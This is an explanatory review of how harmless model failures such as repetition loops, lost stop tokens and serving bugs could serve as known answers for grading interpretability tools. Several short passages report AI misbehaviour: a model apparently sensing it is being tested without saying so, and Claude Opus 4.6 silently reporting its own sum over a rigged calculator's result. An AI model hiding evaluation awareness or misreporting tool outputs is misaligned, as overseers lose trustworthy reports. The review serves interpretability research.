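# Benign generation failures as ground truth for validating interpretability tools

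## Symptoms, causes and what it means to score an interpretability tool

A benign generation failure is a harmless fault in a language model's output that a program can detect. The text repeats itself, breaks off early, runs on past its natural end, or violates a required data format such as JSON. Interpretability tools are methods that explain a model's behaviour from its inputs, its weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). These tools are hard to grade because the true reason for a model's behaviour is usually unknown. Benign failures could serve as test cases because engineers can sometimes find out why one happened and compare a tool's explanation with that cause.

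For example, when a user asks Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, for the International Astronomical Union's 88 constellations, it writes 47 entries, most of them correct, and then gives "Volans", a real southern constellation, for entries 48 to 88. The numbering stays correct to the end. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops in seven of eight runs of this prompt.

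It is less obvious what would count as explaining the repetition. The model may be unable to recall more than about fifty constellations. Some unit inside the network may push it to repeat its last answer, or its training may have rewarded long, complete-looking lists. The software that picks each word was also not set to discourage repetition. All of these could be true at once, and each calls for a different check.

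### How a model writes and stops

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, describe the computation as a running sum. Each token in the text so far starts as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one position. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer *L* is

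h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of [attention output + MLP output].

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Generation ends when the software picks that token or when the output reaches a preset limit, which was 1,536 new tokens in the constellation runs. An answer may therefore stop too early because the model gave the EOS token too much probability or because the limit was too low, and the two outputs can look much the same.

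### What the tools do

Because the layers add their contributions to a common sum, a researcher can alter one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, or to its average value, and records whether the behaviour changes. Activation patching substitutes the value that the component took in a different run, for example one on a slightly altered prompt. In both cases the effect of a set of components S on an input x is a difference between two measurements:

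effect(S, x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced),

where M is some number that tracks the behaviour, such as the probability of the token that begins "Volans" at entry 48.

Running the model once for every component is slow, so attribution methods estimate the effects instead. They take the gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if an activation moved slightly, and multiply it by the size of the change. One version, edge attribution patching, scores every connection in a network from two forward passes and one backward pass. These scores are only linear approximations of a nonlinear system. Other attribution methods score the words of the prompt instead of the components, and Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different answers for the same output.

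A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the current list entry repeats the previous one. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no such labels. An SAE is a separate network that encodes an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, then reconstructs the activation from them. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, so most features stay at zero for any given token. People, or more often language models, then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it. The label is a guess about what the feature represents, and finding out whether the feature has any effect in the model requires intervening on it.

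Two newer families of tools produce ordinary prose. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues inserted the activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, scaled them to match the size of the vectors already there, and added a question in plain English. They trained the oracles on about a million examples: questions about a hidden instruction, yes-or-no classifications, and guesses at the words just before or after the activation. A user could then ask what the model was about to repeat, although the training did not involve loops.

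A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations without being given a question to answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The description gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Their NLAs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. However, the descriptions also made false statements about the text the model had been reading, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat through training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA got the theme right but named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention.

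This sort of output is hard to judge because it is fluent. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that such tools can partly reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and then infer a plausible explanation from the prompt, much as an outsider would. That explanation might be correct, but it would draw little on the model's internal workings.

### A known symptom is not a known cause

In the constellation example, anyone can verify the symptom, which is that entries 48 to 88 are identical. The cause is whatever factor, had it been different, would have prevented the fault, and reading the list doesn't reveal it. Most of the difficulty in using benign failures as tests comes from this gap between symptom and cause. Even a checker that flags loops with perfect accuracy doesn't provide the ground truth needed to score a tool meant to explain them.

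The definition of a cause is also broad. If the output limit had been 400 tokens, most of the repeated entries would not have appeared, and if someone had zeroed an entire layer, the model might have produced gibberish with no loop in it. Both would count as causes, though neither explains much. A useful ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the tool, has to specify the alternative being compared and include evidence that the change removes the fault while leaving the rest of the behaviour mostly unchanged.

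Causes in this sense can lie at four levels, one of which is the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) examines a case in which Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with parameters called "max" and "min", giving the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, the model gave the wrong range in one of 30. This showed, without looking inside the network, that the names were a cause of the error.

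Other causes lie in a component of the network. In Gemma 4 E2B, Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the sign of one neuron's output, and the loops disappeared on the prompts and random seeds they had used to find the neuron. It takes more experiments to determine whether that neuron produces the loops or is only a convenient place to disrupt them.

A third possibility is that the fault comes from the training data or the reward. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the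 response was still in the original language. This is good evidence that the examples caused the fault, but only retraining the model without them would fully meet the definition of a cause.

Finally, the decoding or serving software may be responsible. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised it to 1.30 on the related model Gemma 4 E4B, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length with steadily worsening syntax, because code has to repeat its own keywords. At 1.15 the code was unaffected. They also found two looping outputs from their largest model that did not loop when rerun through a different software library.

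One failure can have causes at several of these levels at once. The Russian replies had a source in the training data, a representation of the mistaken belief about the user inside the network, and presumably some feature of the prompts that set them off. Knowing one of these does not reveal the others, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues state that their explanations cover the effects of prompt edits, not the internal computation or the training data. Their result for the renamed parameters could show that a tool had wrongly attributed the failure to, say, the length of the script, but not that it had named the wrong neuron.

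| Level of the cause | How to establish it | What it can be used to score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Edit the wording and rerun many times | Attribution to words; explanations that imply a prediction about the edit |
| Component | Ablate or patch the part and compare with random parts | Attribution to neurons, attention heads or SAE features |
| Training data or reward | Retrain with the data or reward corrected | Methods that trace behaviour to data; investigators working with a tool |
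| Decoding or serving software | Change the setting or the library and keep the weights fixed | Whether a tool reports a fault in the network when the fault lies outside it |

People checked the training data because of a suspicion they formed from the NLA's descriptions, which contained no statement that the data were malformed. In a case like this, we should measure uplift, or how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it. A strong investigator might have guessed at mistranslated data from the Russian replies alone, in which case the tool deserves little credit for a correct diagnosis.

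### Three tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the behaviour. Researchers test this in three main ways, and an explanation may pass one and fail another.

The most common test is to remove the part that the explanation identifies and see whether the behaviour goes away. Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score, equal to one minus the ratio of the behaviour after ablation to the behaviour before. If a model loops in 80 of 100 runs, and in 8 of 100 after ablation, the score is 1 − 8/80, or 0.9. The score means little on its own, because many kinds of damage can interrupt a loop. It needs a matched random control, which is an edit of the same size, type and location applied to components picked at random. If random edits also bring the loops down to 8, the part the tool identified matters no more to the looping than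 parts picked at random. The test can also miss a real cause, because networks often have several routes to the same output, and another route may take over when one is removed.

Lazaridis and colleagues point out that an output that passes their loop check may still be incomplete or wrong. For example, a model that replaced its 41 copies of "Volans" with 41 invented constellations would pass.

The second test is sufficiency. The researcher keeps the named part as it is, replaces everything else with values from a reference run in which the failure does not occur, and checks whether the failure still occurs. Few explanations do well on this test. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of connected components that is supposed to carry out some behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.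 The test is especially hard to apply to long loops, because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, whereas the constellation list goes wrong over hundreds of tokens. The components that start the repetition at entry 48 also may not be the ones that sustain it at entry 80.

The remaining test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on changed inputs. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as the rate of correct predictions with the explanation minus the rate without it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a large evaluation on this idea. They treat a claim that an edit would change the behaviour as true if the edit moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moves the rate by at most 15. The test is attractive because researchers don't need to know the full cause of the behaviour.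 They only need to run the edited prompt and count how often the behaviour occurs.

However, predicting failures is a less strict test of an interpretability tool than it seems. The rule "this model loops on lists of more than fifty items" might predict failures well but would reveal nothing about the network's internals. A tool could also correctly identify the neuron that drives a loop without helping its user predict which prompts will trigger it. For debugging, knowing the neuron might be more useful than knowing the rule.

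Scoring a tool can also be circular. Attribution scores estimate the effects of ablation, so they are usually graded by their correlation with measured ablation effects, but those measurements cannot be used to grade ablation itself. For a similar reason, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues let their tools read activations but not intervene. A tool that could alter the prompt or the network could come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

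### The case for harmless failures

Safety researchers would most like to validate their tools on behaviour such as deception, but they lack ground truth for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They acknowledge that they could not check the readings against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They relied on indirect evidence, such as whether the readings fell when they made the test scenarios more realistic. With a loop, researchers can at least agree that the behaviour occurred.

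Loops are also quick to collect. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) counted a text as repetitive if the same sequence of ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. It collected 1,000 such texts from each language model it studied, and generating them took less than two hours on a single graphics processor. Researchers can publish the whole collection without worrying about misuse. By contrast, Barez and colleagues warn that a detailed account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help an attacker get around the refusal.

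A program can identify some failures with more certainty than others. A JSON parser accepts a text or rejects it, and the record of a run shows whether generation ended with the EOS token or at the limit. Loops are less clear-cut. Lazaridis and colleagues' detector looks for a block of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times at the end of the output, or for at least four consecutive lines with the same content. When people checked 81 outputs by hand without seeing the detector's results, about 88 per cent of the loops it had flagged were real, and it had caught about 82 per cent of those present. These figures are respectable, but they limit how finely anyone can compare tools, because a small difference in loop rates could come from the detector.

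With a fixed random seed, the same prompt gives the same output, so different groups can study the same failure, but only if they use the same version of the same software. Otherwise the failure may disappear, as two loops did under another library.

The claim that such failures are frequent needs the most qualification. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of models on everyday digital work, found violations of the required output format in 33 of 462 runs by low-cost models and in one of 308 runs by frontier models. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in malformed output, which made up 30 per cent of task failures on a small Llama model, 7 per cent on a larger one and under 1 per cent on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Format failures are thus becoming rare in the models that matter most for safety. They remain common in small models, many of which have open weights, so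 outside researchers can apply every kind of tool to them. Larger models can still get stuck in loops. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did so in five of eight runs when it reasoned at length about the episodes of a television series. Still, a test set of benign failures will mostly provide evidence about weaker models, and whether success on loops would carry over to deception is a separate question.

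### Claims that could turn out false

Researchers were calling for tests of this kind before most of the tools existed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. Researchers would produce a striking picture of which parts of an image a network was supposedly using, or find a neuron that responded to cats, and treat the result as an explanation without asking what evidence would count against it. Some of the pictures barely changed when other researchers scrambled the network's weights.

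Their remedy was to strengthen the hypothesis step by step, using the example of the idea that neurons tuned to particular features matter to a network. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to be false. We can test whether such neurons exist, but their existence proves little. A stronger, causal claim is that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that the loss of accuracy will be proportional to how selective each neuron is and will occur on the images that contain its feature. It also predicts that this loss will be smaller or larger than the loss from removing a pattern spread over many neurons, depending on which of two rival theories is right.

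The same distinctions apply to the constellation loop. "The model has a repetition mechanism" is the vague version. That a neuron is active during the loop is an observation, and almost any loop will have several such neurons. A claim worth testing is that altering this neuron will reduce loops on prompts not used to choose it, by more than altering random neurons in the same layer, and without preventing the repetition that a poem or computer program needs.

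Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the argument to debugging in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. An engineer who wants to repair a model needs to know which part to change and what the change will do, so an explanation that no result could contradict is of no use. They think many current causal claims fall short because altering a supposed feature often affects several behaviours, the same alteration can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour with no principled way to choose between them. They ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria of success. A benign failure supplies clear criteria with almost no extra work, but it doesn't guarantee a stable causal unit or predictable effects. A tool may fail on loops simply because there is no compact cause to find.

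As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to score a range of interpretability tools on looping, truncation and format failures. The benchmarks that Barez and colleagues describe in their survey measure other things. MIB tests whether methods can find circuits and causal variables in standardised tasks, AxBench tests how well methods steer a model towards a given concept, RAVEL tests whether methods can locate the features of a concept, and SAEBench evaluates only sparse autoencoders. The survey also lists shared benchmarks among the field's open problems, along with the more basic question of whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth. The evidence on benign failures therefore comes from separate studies that use different models and definitions of success, and few of them were designed to grade a tool.

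## Failures whose causes are on record

Engineers have found the causes of several benign failures without interpreting the network's activations. They compared logs, changed one setting at a time, or retrained a model with a suspected fault corrected. These cases could supply known answers for grading interpretability tools, but the evidence for their causes varies. For one failure, researchers removed the cause and retrained models from three families. For others, a company has published a convincing account with some figures but no experiment that isolates the cause.

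### Two tokens for "stop"

In the best-documented case, a model fails to end its answers. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, a training method in which a small "student" model generates answers and a stronger "teacher" model scores every token in them. The main student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, which its developer had trained further to hold conversations. Training ran for 200 steps on mathematics problems, with 64 answers per step. The student's answers grew longer until many reached the limit of 7,168 tokens. Often the student reached the correct answer early, then kept repeating or re-checking it until the software cut it off.

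The cause was a disagreement about how to stop. Qwen3's vocabulary has more than one token that can end a text. The base model ends with a token that marks the end of a document, while the conversational model mostly uses one that marks the end of a chat message. For each token the student picks, the training signal is

A = log(teacher's probability of that token) − log(student's probability of that token).

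A positive value makes the student more likely to pick the token again, and a negative value makes it less likely. Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives its document token a probability of 0.8. The teacher would also stop here, but with the message token, so it gives the document token only 0.001. Then A = ln(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7, and training pushes hard against stopping even though both models would stop at this point. If we instead count all stop tokens as one action, and the teacher gives them 0.9 in total, A = ln(0.9/0.8), or about +0.12, and training pushes slightly towards stopping.

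In the real runs, the probability of the student's own stop token at the end of its answers fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero. The student did not learn to use the teacher's message token instead, because the teacher scores only the tokens the student picks, and that token's probability was about 10⁻¹¹. Even if every answer had run to the limit, 200 steps would have produced about 92 million tokens, giving the student roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the message token even once.

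Yang and colleagues added the message token to the decoder's stop list, so that the software would end the text when either token appeared, but the answers grew almost exactly as before. A stop list only takes effect after the student has picked a token. The student still almost never picked the message token, and training still penalised it for picking the document token.

Three other repairs worked, and all of them change the probabilities that go into A. The first transfers the teacher's whole stopping probability to the student's document token. The second pools all the stop tokens into a single action for both models, as in the calculation above. The third makes the same transfer as the first on the teacher's side and also removes every other stop token from the student's choices. With any of these repairs, answer length and the share of answers that hit the limit stayed much closer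 to the teacher's, and the student's probability of stopping no longer collapsed.

This is strong evidence for a cause in training, because the researchers retrained the model with the suspected fault corrected. The failed stop-list repair also counts against a cause in the decoding software. The pooled version also shortened answers substantially in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The Gemma result is especially useful because the student's and teacher's configuration files list the same two stop tokens, so comparing the files would not have revealed the problem. The models differed only in which token they had learned to use.

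Yang and colleagues also tested a case where their explanation predicts no failure. They used K2-Horizon, a model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Students that started from the later checkpoints already gave substantial probability to the teacher's stop token, and their stopping did not collapse under ordinary distillation. Pooling the tokens changed little for these students.

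The mismatch does not explain all of the growth, however. Even with the pooled signal, answers in all three families first lengthened and then shortened again, and Llama's remained well above the teacher's length. Yang and colleagues give a possible reason. The signal scores each token separately and ignores how far the student will drift from the teacher if it keeps writing. They show that, compared with an objective that counts this later drift, the push towards stopping at a given point is weaker by

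p × C,

where p is the student's probability of stopping there and C is the average drift still to come, measured as a divergence between the two models' distributions. Neither quantity can be negative, so the simpler signal never pushes harder towards stopping than the fuller one, and the gap closes as the student comes to resemble the teacher. The authors call this a plausible contributor and do not claim more. Because the missing push is proportional to p, it also shrinks when the student has almost no probability of stopping, so it is hard to say how much of the growth it accounts for.

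They have no explanation for what happened late in the longest K2-Horizon runs, which started from the pretrained copy and lasted 400 steps. At first, this student gave the teacher's stop token enough probability to pick it sometimes, and under ordinary distillation it gradually switched to that token. Later, the probability of both stop tokens fell towards zero, and almost every answer ran to the length limit. The same collapse happened more gradually with the pooled signal, so the mismatch cannot be the whole cause. Other groups have attributed similar growth in answer length to a bias in distillation towards long, repetitive text, to length limits that were set too high, or to a loss of variety in the student's output. Overlong answers from a distilled model are therefore not enough to show that the mismatch caused them, and a test set would need to include only the runs in which correcting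 the mismatch helped.

A test based on this failure would also have to specify what a tool should find. A tool applied to the trained student could correctly show that the model gives its stop token almost no probability, but this only restates the symptom, and anyone can read it from the output probabilities. The cause lies in the training signal, and the student's activations may contain no trace of it. A fair test would measure whether investigators with the tool discover the mismatch sooner than investigators who have only the answers and the training code.

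### Answers cut off by a limit

The length limit was one cause of the cut-off answers in these runs. A run's log can confirm this, but it does not show why the model was still writing. Raising the limit would help to explain that, because a model that only needed more tokens would finish, while a student that had lost its stop token would produce more repetition. Benchmark makers who skip this test may penalise a tool for finding no fault in a network that has none.

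The program that grades the answers can also mark correct ones wrong. One of the graders that Yang and colleagues used looks for the final answer in the last 300 characters, so it can miss a correct answer if the student then repeats itself at length. It also failed to read some answers that the Qwen3 models had set out as displayed formulas. The teacher scored 6.28 per cent with the original grader and 24.34 per cent after the researchers extended it to accept equivalent layouts. The original had rejected about three-quarters of the teacher's correct answers because of their layout. An interpretability tool would have found no cause for those "failures" in the model, because the grader had produced them.

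### Prompts that end inside a token

Some failures come from the way software divides text into tokens. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that ends with "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. In the model's training data, "processing" was nearly always a single token. The software encodes the unfinished word as "process" followed by "in", and in the training data that sequence is a sign that the word is not "processing".

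English speakers rarely run into this problem because they usually end a prompt with a complete word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and tokens often join the end of one word to the start of the next. Xu and colleagues found that between 14 and 25 per cent of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

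To measure the effect on accuracy, they asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition. One version of each prompt ended at a word boundary that fell inside a token, and the other ended at the previous token boundary. The correct continuation was obvious in both because the full sentence was in the prompt. Accuracy was 60 to 95 percentage points lower when the prompt ended inside a token. For example, given the Chinese for "It is", a Qwen3 model skipped the word for "a" and wrote the word for "island", because its vocabulary has a single token for "is a". Larger models did no better and often did worse.

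The cause here lies in the prompt and the software that encodes it, and the evidence for this is about as strong as such evidence gets. The two versions of a prompt differ only in where they end. An exact correction, which considers every sequence of tokens that could produce the text the user typed, raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100 per cent without changing the weights. A simpler method called token healing, which removes the last token and makes the model's continuation start with the removed text, gave mixed results.

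These prompts would be a hard test for tools that score the words of a prompt by their influence, because the fault comes from a token boundary that a user reading the prompt cannot see. A tool might correctly give the final "is" a high score and still mislead its user, since the model handles the same word well when the software encodes it together with the text that follows.

### Thinking that does not end when told to

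Reasoning models write out their working, then a special end-of-thinking token, then the answer. To save computing time, some methods insert this token as soon as the model's trial answers look confident or stop changing. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model may carry on reasoning in the space meant for the answer and later write a second end-of-thinking token itself. With one early-exit method, this happened in 34 per cent of answers from QwQ-32B, averaged over five benchmarks, but in only about 1 per cent of those from Qwen3-14B.

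The inserted end-of-thinking token looks like the trigger. When R1-Distill-14B ended its reasoning unaided on a set of mathematics problems, it never wrote a second such token. When the software inserted the first one, the model rarely wrote a second if the cut had removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but did so about 40 per cent of the time if it had removed more than nine-tenths. The unwanted text was also longer where the software had cut more reasoning, and it contained almost all the uses of "Wait", a word these models often write when they reconsider a step. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the problems on which the model stopped by itself may differ from the others, but it still makes a cause in the decoding procedure very likely.

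The evidence about what goes wrong inside the network is weaker. Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens paid too little attention to the inserted one. When they added a constant to the inserted token's attention score in every layer while the model wrote its answer, the model produced a second end-of-thinking token less often and its answers were shorter. The same change at other positions, including the token just before, did not have this effect. The experiment shows that more attention to the token can stop the reasoning, but it doesn't establish that too little attention kept the reasoning going, since a strong enough signal might override some other cause.

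After the repair, the second end-of-thinking token reappeared in only 19 per cent of 99 mathematics answers that had shown the fault, but accuracy fell from 92 to 80 per cent. Apparently, some of the reasoning that should have ended was still useful. We would miss the drop in accuracy if we graded a tool only on whether its suggested edit removed the extra token.

### The goblins

In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. This fault is milder than an endless answer. It is harmless, and a program can count the words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When the problem grew worse with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's staff noticed that much of it came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for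 the chatbot. That setting produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language but did not mention goblins, so the staff looked at the training, which used a reward signal to favour answers that suited the personality. They compared answers to the same problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the answers with either word scored higher, compared with about half if the words had made no difference to the reward.

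The habit also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when they were present. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them, and that later training strengthened it because the company used some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

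This account of how the reward caused the habit is persuasive, but less firm than the one for the stop tokens. OpenAI does not report how often the same reward favoured other playful words, which would show whether creatures were special. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that shows the effect of the instructions, not the reward. OpenAI has since both removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so the absence of goblins in a later model would not show how much each change had contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation ended and had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent.

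The transfer is the most interesting part for testing interpretability tools. A tool applied to an ordinary GPT-5.5 answer might find a feature for whimsical creatures and correctly show that it made "goblin" more likely. But the tool would have no obvious way to connect that feature to a personality that the user had not selected and GPT-5.5 never offered.

### Faults in the serving software

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models and described the bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

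One was a routing error. From 5 August, software sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, after which the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour.

Another bug, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

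The remaining bug was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens before the software chooses among them. Anthropic's engineers had found a related problem in December 2024, when the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then rewrote the code in August 2025 to fix the underlying precision problem. The rewrite exposed a different fault in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips. This fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

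Anthropic attributes all the complaints to infrastructure, so the cause lies in the serving software. However, the company's account of the bugs changed over eight days. Its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September and added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, and the postmortem described three bugs on 17 September. The bugs overlapped in time and had different symptoms on different hardware. A benchmark based on the 9 September report would have had an incomplete list of causes.

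Unlike the other cases, these bugs could serve as negative examples for testing interpretability tools, though Anthropic did not use them this way. If the network is sound and the software around it is at fault, a tool should find nothing in the network that caused the failure. A tool that attributes the Thai greeting to a "Thai" feature inside Claude is wrong, however plausible the explanation sounds.

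The fairest place to run such a test is just before the first bad token. Once a Thai word is in the text, the model reads it, and its activations will probably represent Thai from then on. A tool that reports this is correct about the activations and wrong only if it presents the representation as the reason the word appeared. The compiler bug would make the cleanest case because it acted after the network had computed its probabilities. The routing error is less suitable because a server set up for much longer texts might have run the network differently.

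In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. An interpretability tool would have been correct to report that information about earlier decisions was missing, but not that the model's memory mechanism was damaged.

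The same update describes a cause in the prompt. In April Anthropic had added an instruction that limited the text between the agent's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Engineers then ablated the prompt, removing lines to see what each one did. In one evaluation the instruction lowered performance by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew it. The evidence is good, though Anthropic says the instruction harmed performance in combination with other prompt changes.

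### Causes found with the help of a tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to study several odd behaviours of Claude Opus 4.6. One was replying to English prompts in Russian, which they traced to training examples in which only the prompt had been translated. This was part of a wider problem with switching languages. They examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the NLA descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the descriptions were not naming foreign languages at random.

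In another case, which they call answer thrashing, the model kept giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, for example 48 when its own working repeatedly came to 24. It seemed to grow frustrated. Anthropic had already devoted a section of its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 to this behaviour. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers from its training data. They had this hypothesis before they used the NLA, which could then support it.

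They also studied a failure whose cause seems to lie in the network's computation. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this explanation because a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only where the model stated its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict and had not planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but the graph does not test it.

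Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested how much the NLA contributed to these diagnoses by checking whether a language model could guess the causes without it. Three of the four had also worked on the NLA paper. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for their five best hypotheses. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they could not have memorised the answers from it. A third model judged whether any hypothesis matched the published cause. The test also included a case that was not a failure, in which Opus 4.6 chose a rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet.

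| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess correct | Opus 4.1: correct within three | Opus 4.5: first guess correct | Opus 4.5: correct within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported calculator result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

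Karvonen, Ong and colleagues expect that a frontier model could guess roughly the right cause of most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. If so, they write, identifying the correct hypothesis is an important skill to improve. It would also mean that a correct diagnosis made with an interpretability tool is not enough to show that the tool helped.

The result is limited because it covers only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them unintentionally. Even when one of five guesses is correct, the investigator still has to rule out the other four. For language switching, Opus 4.5 put the right cause first in only three of its ten attempts. The NLA descriptions may have saved the researchers some of the work of ruling out wrong causes by pointing to the user's supposed native language, but nobody has measured how much.

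## What studies of model internals say about repetition

Most of the causes that engineers have documented lie in the training, the prompt or the software. For repetition, researchers have also found attention heads, neurons and features inside the network that become active during loops. Altering some of these parts changes how often a model loops. They could serve as known answers for tools that attribute behaviour to components, but only if the same parts matter whenever a model repeats itself, and the evidence suggests that different parts matter in different cases.

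### Induction heads

An attention module contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights, which add up to one. An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. For example, if the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, the head makes C more likely to come next.

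1. In an earlier layer, another head copies to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of C now carries the information that the previous token was B.
2. The last position holds the second B. From there, the induction head gives most of its weight to positions whose record says B, which here means the position of C.
3. The head copies C into the running sum at the last position, and C becomes more probable as the next token.

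If the software picks C, the text becomes A B C A B C. The same steps then favour A, because A followed the first C, and then B. Each repetition adds more matching positions, all of which support the same continuation.

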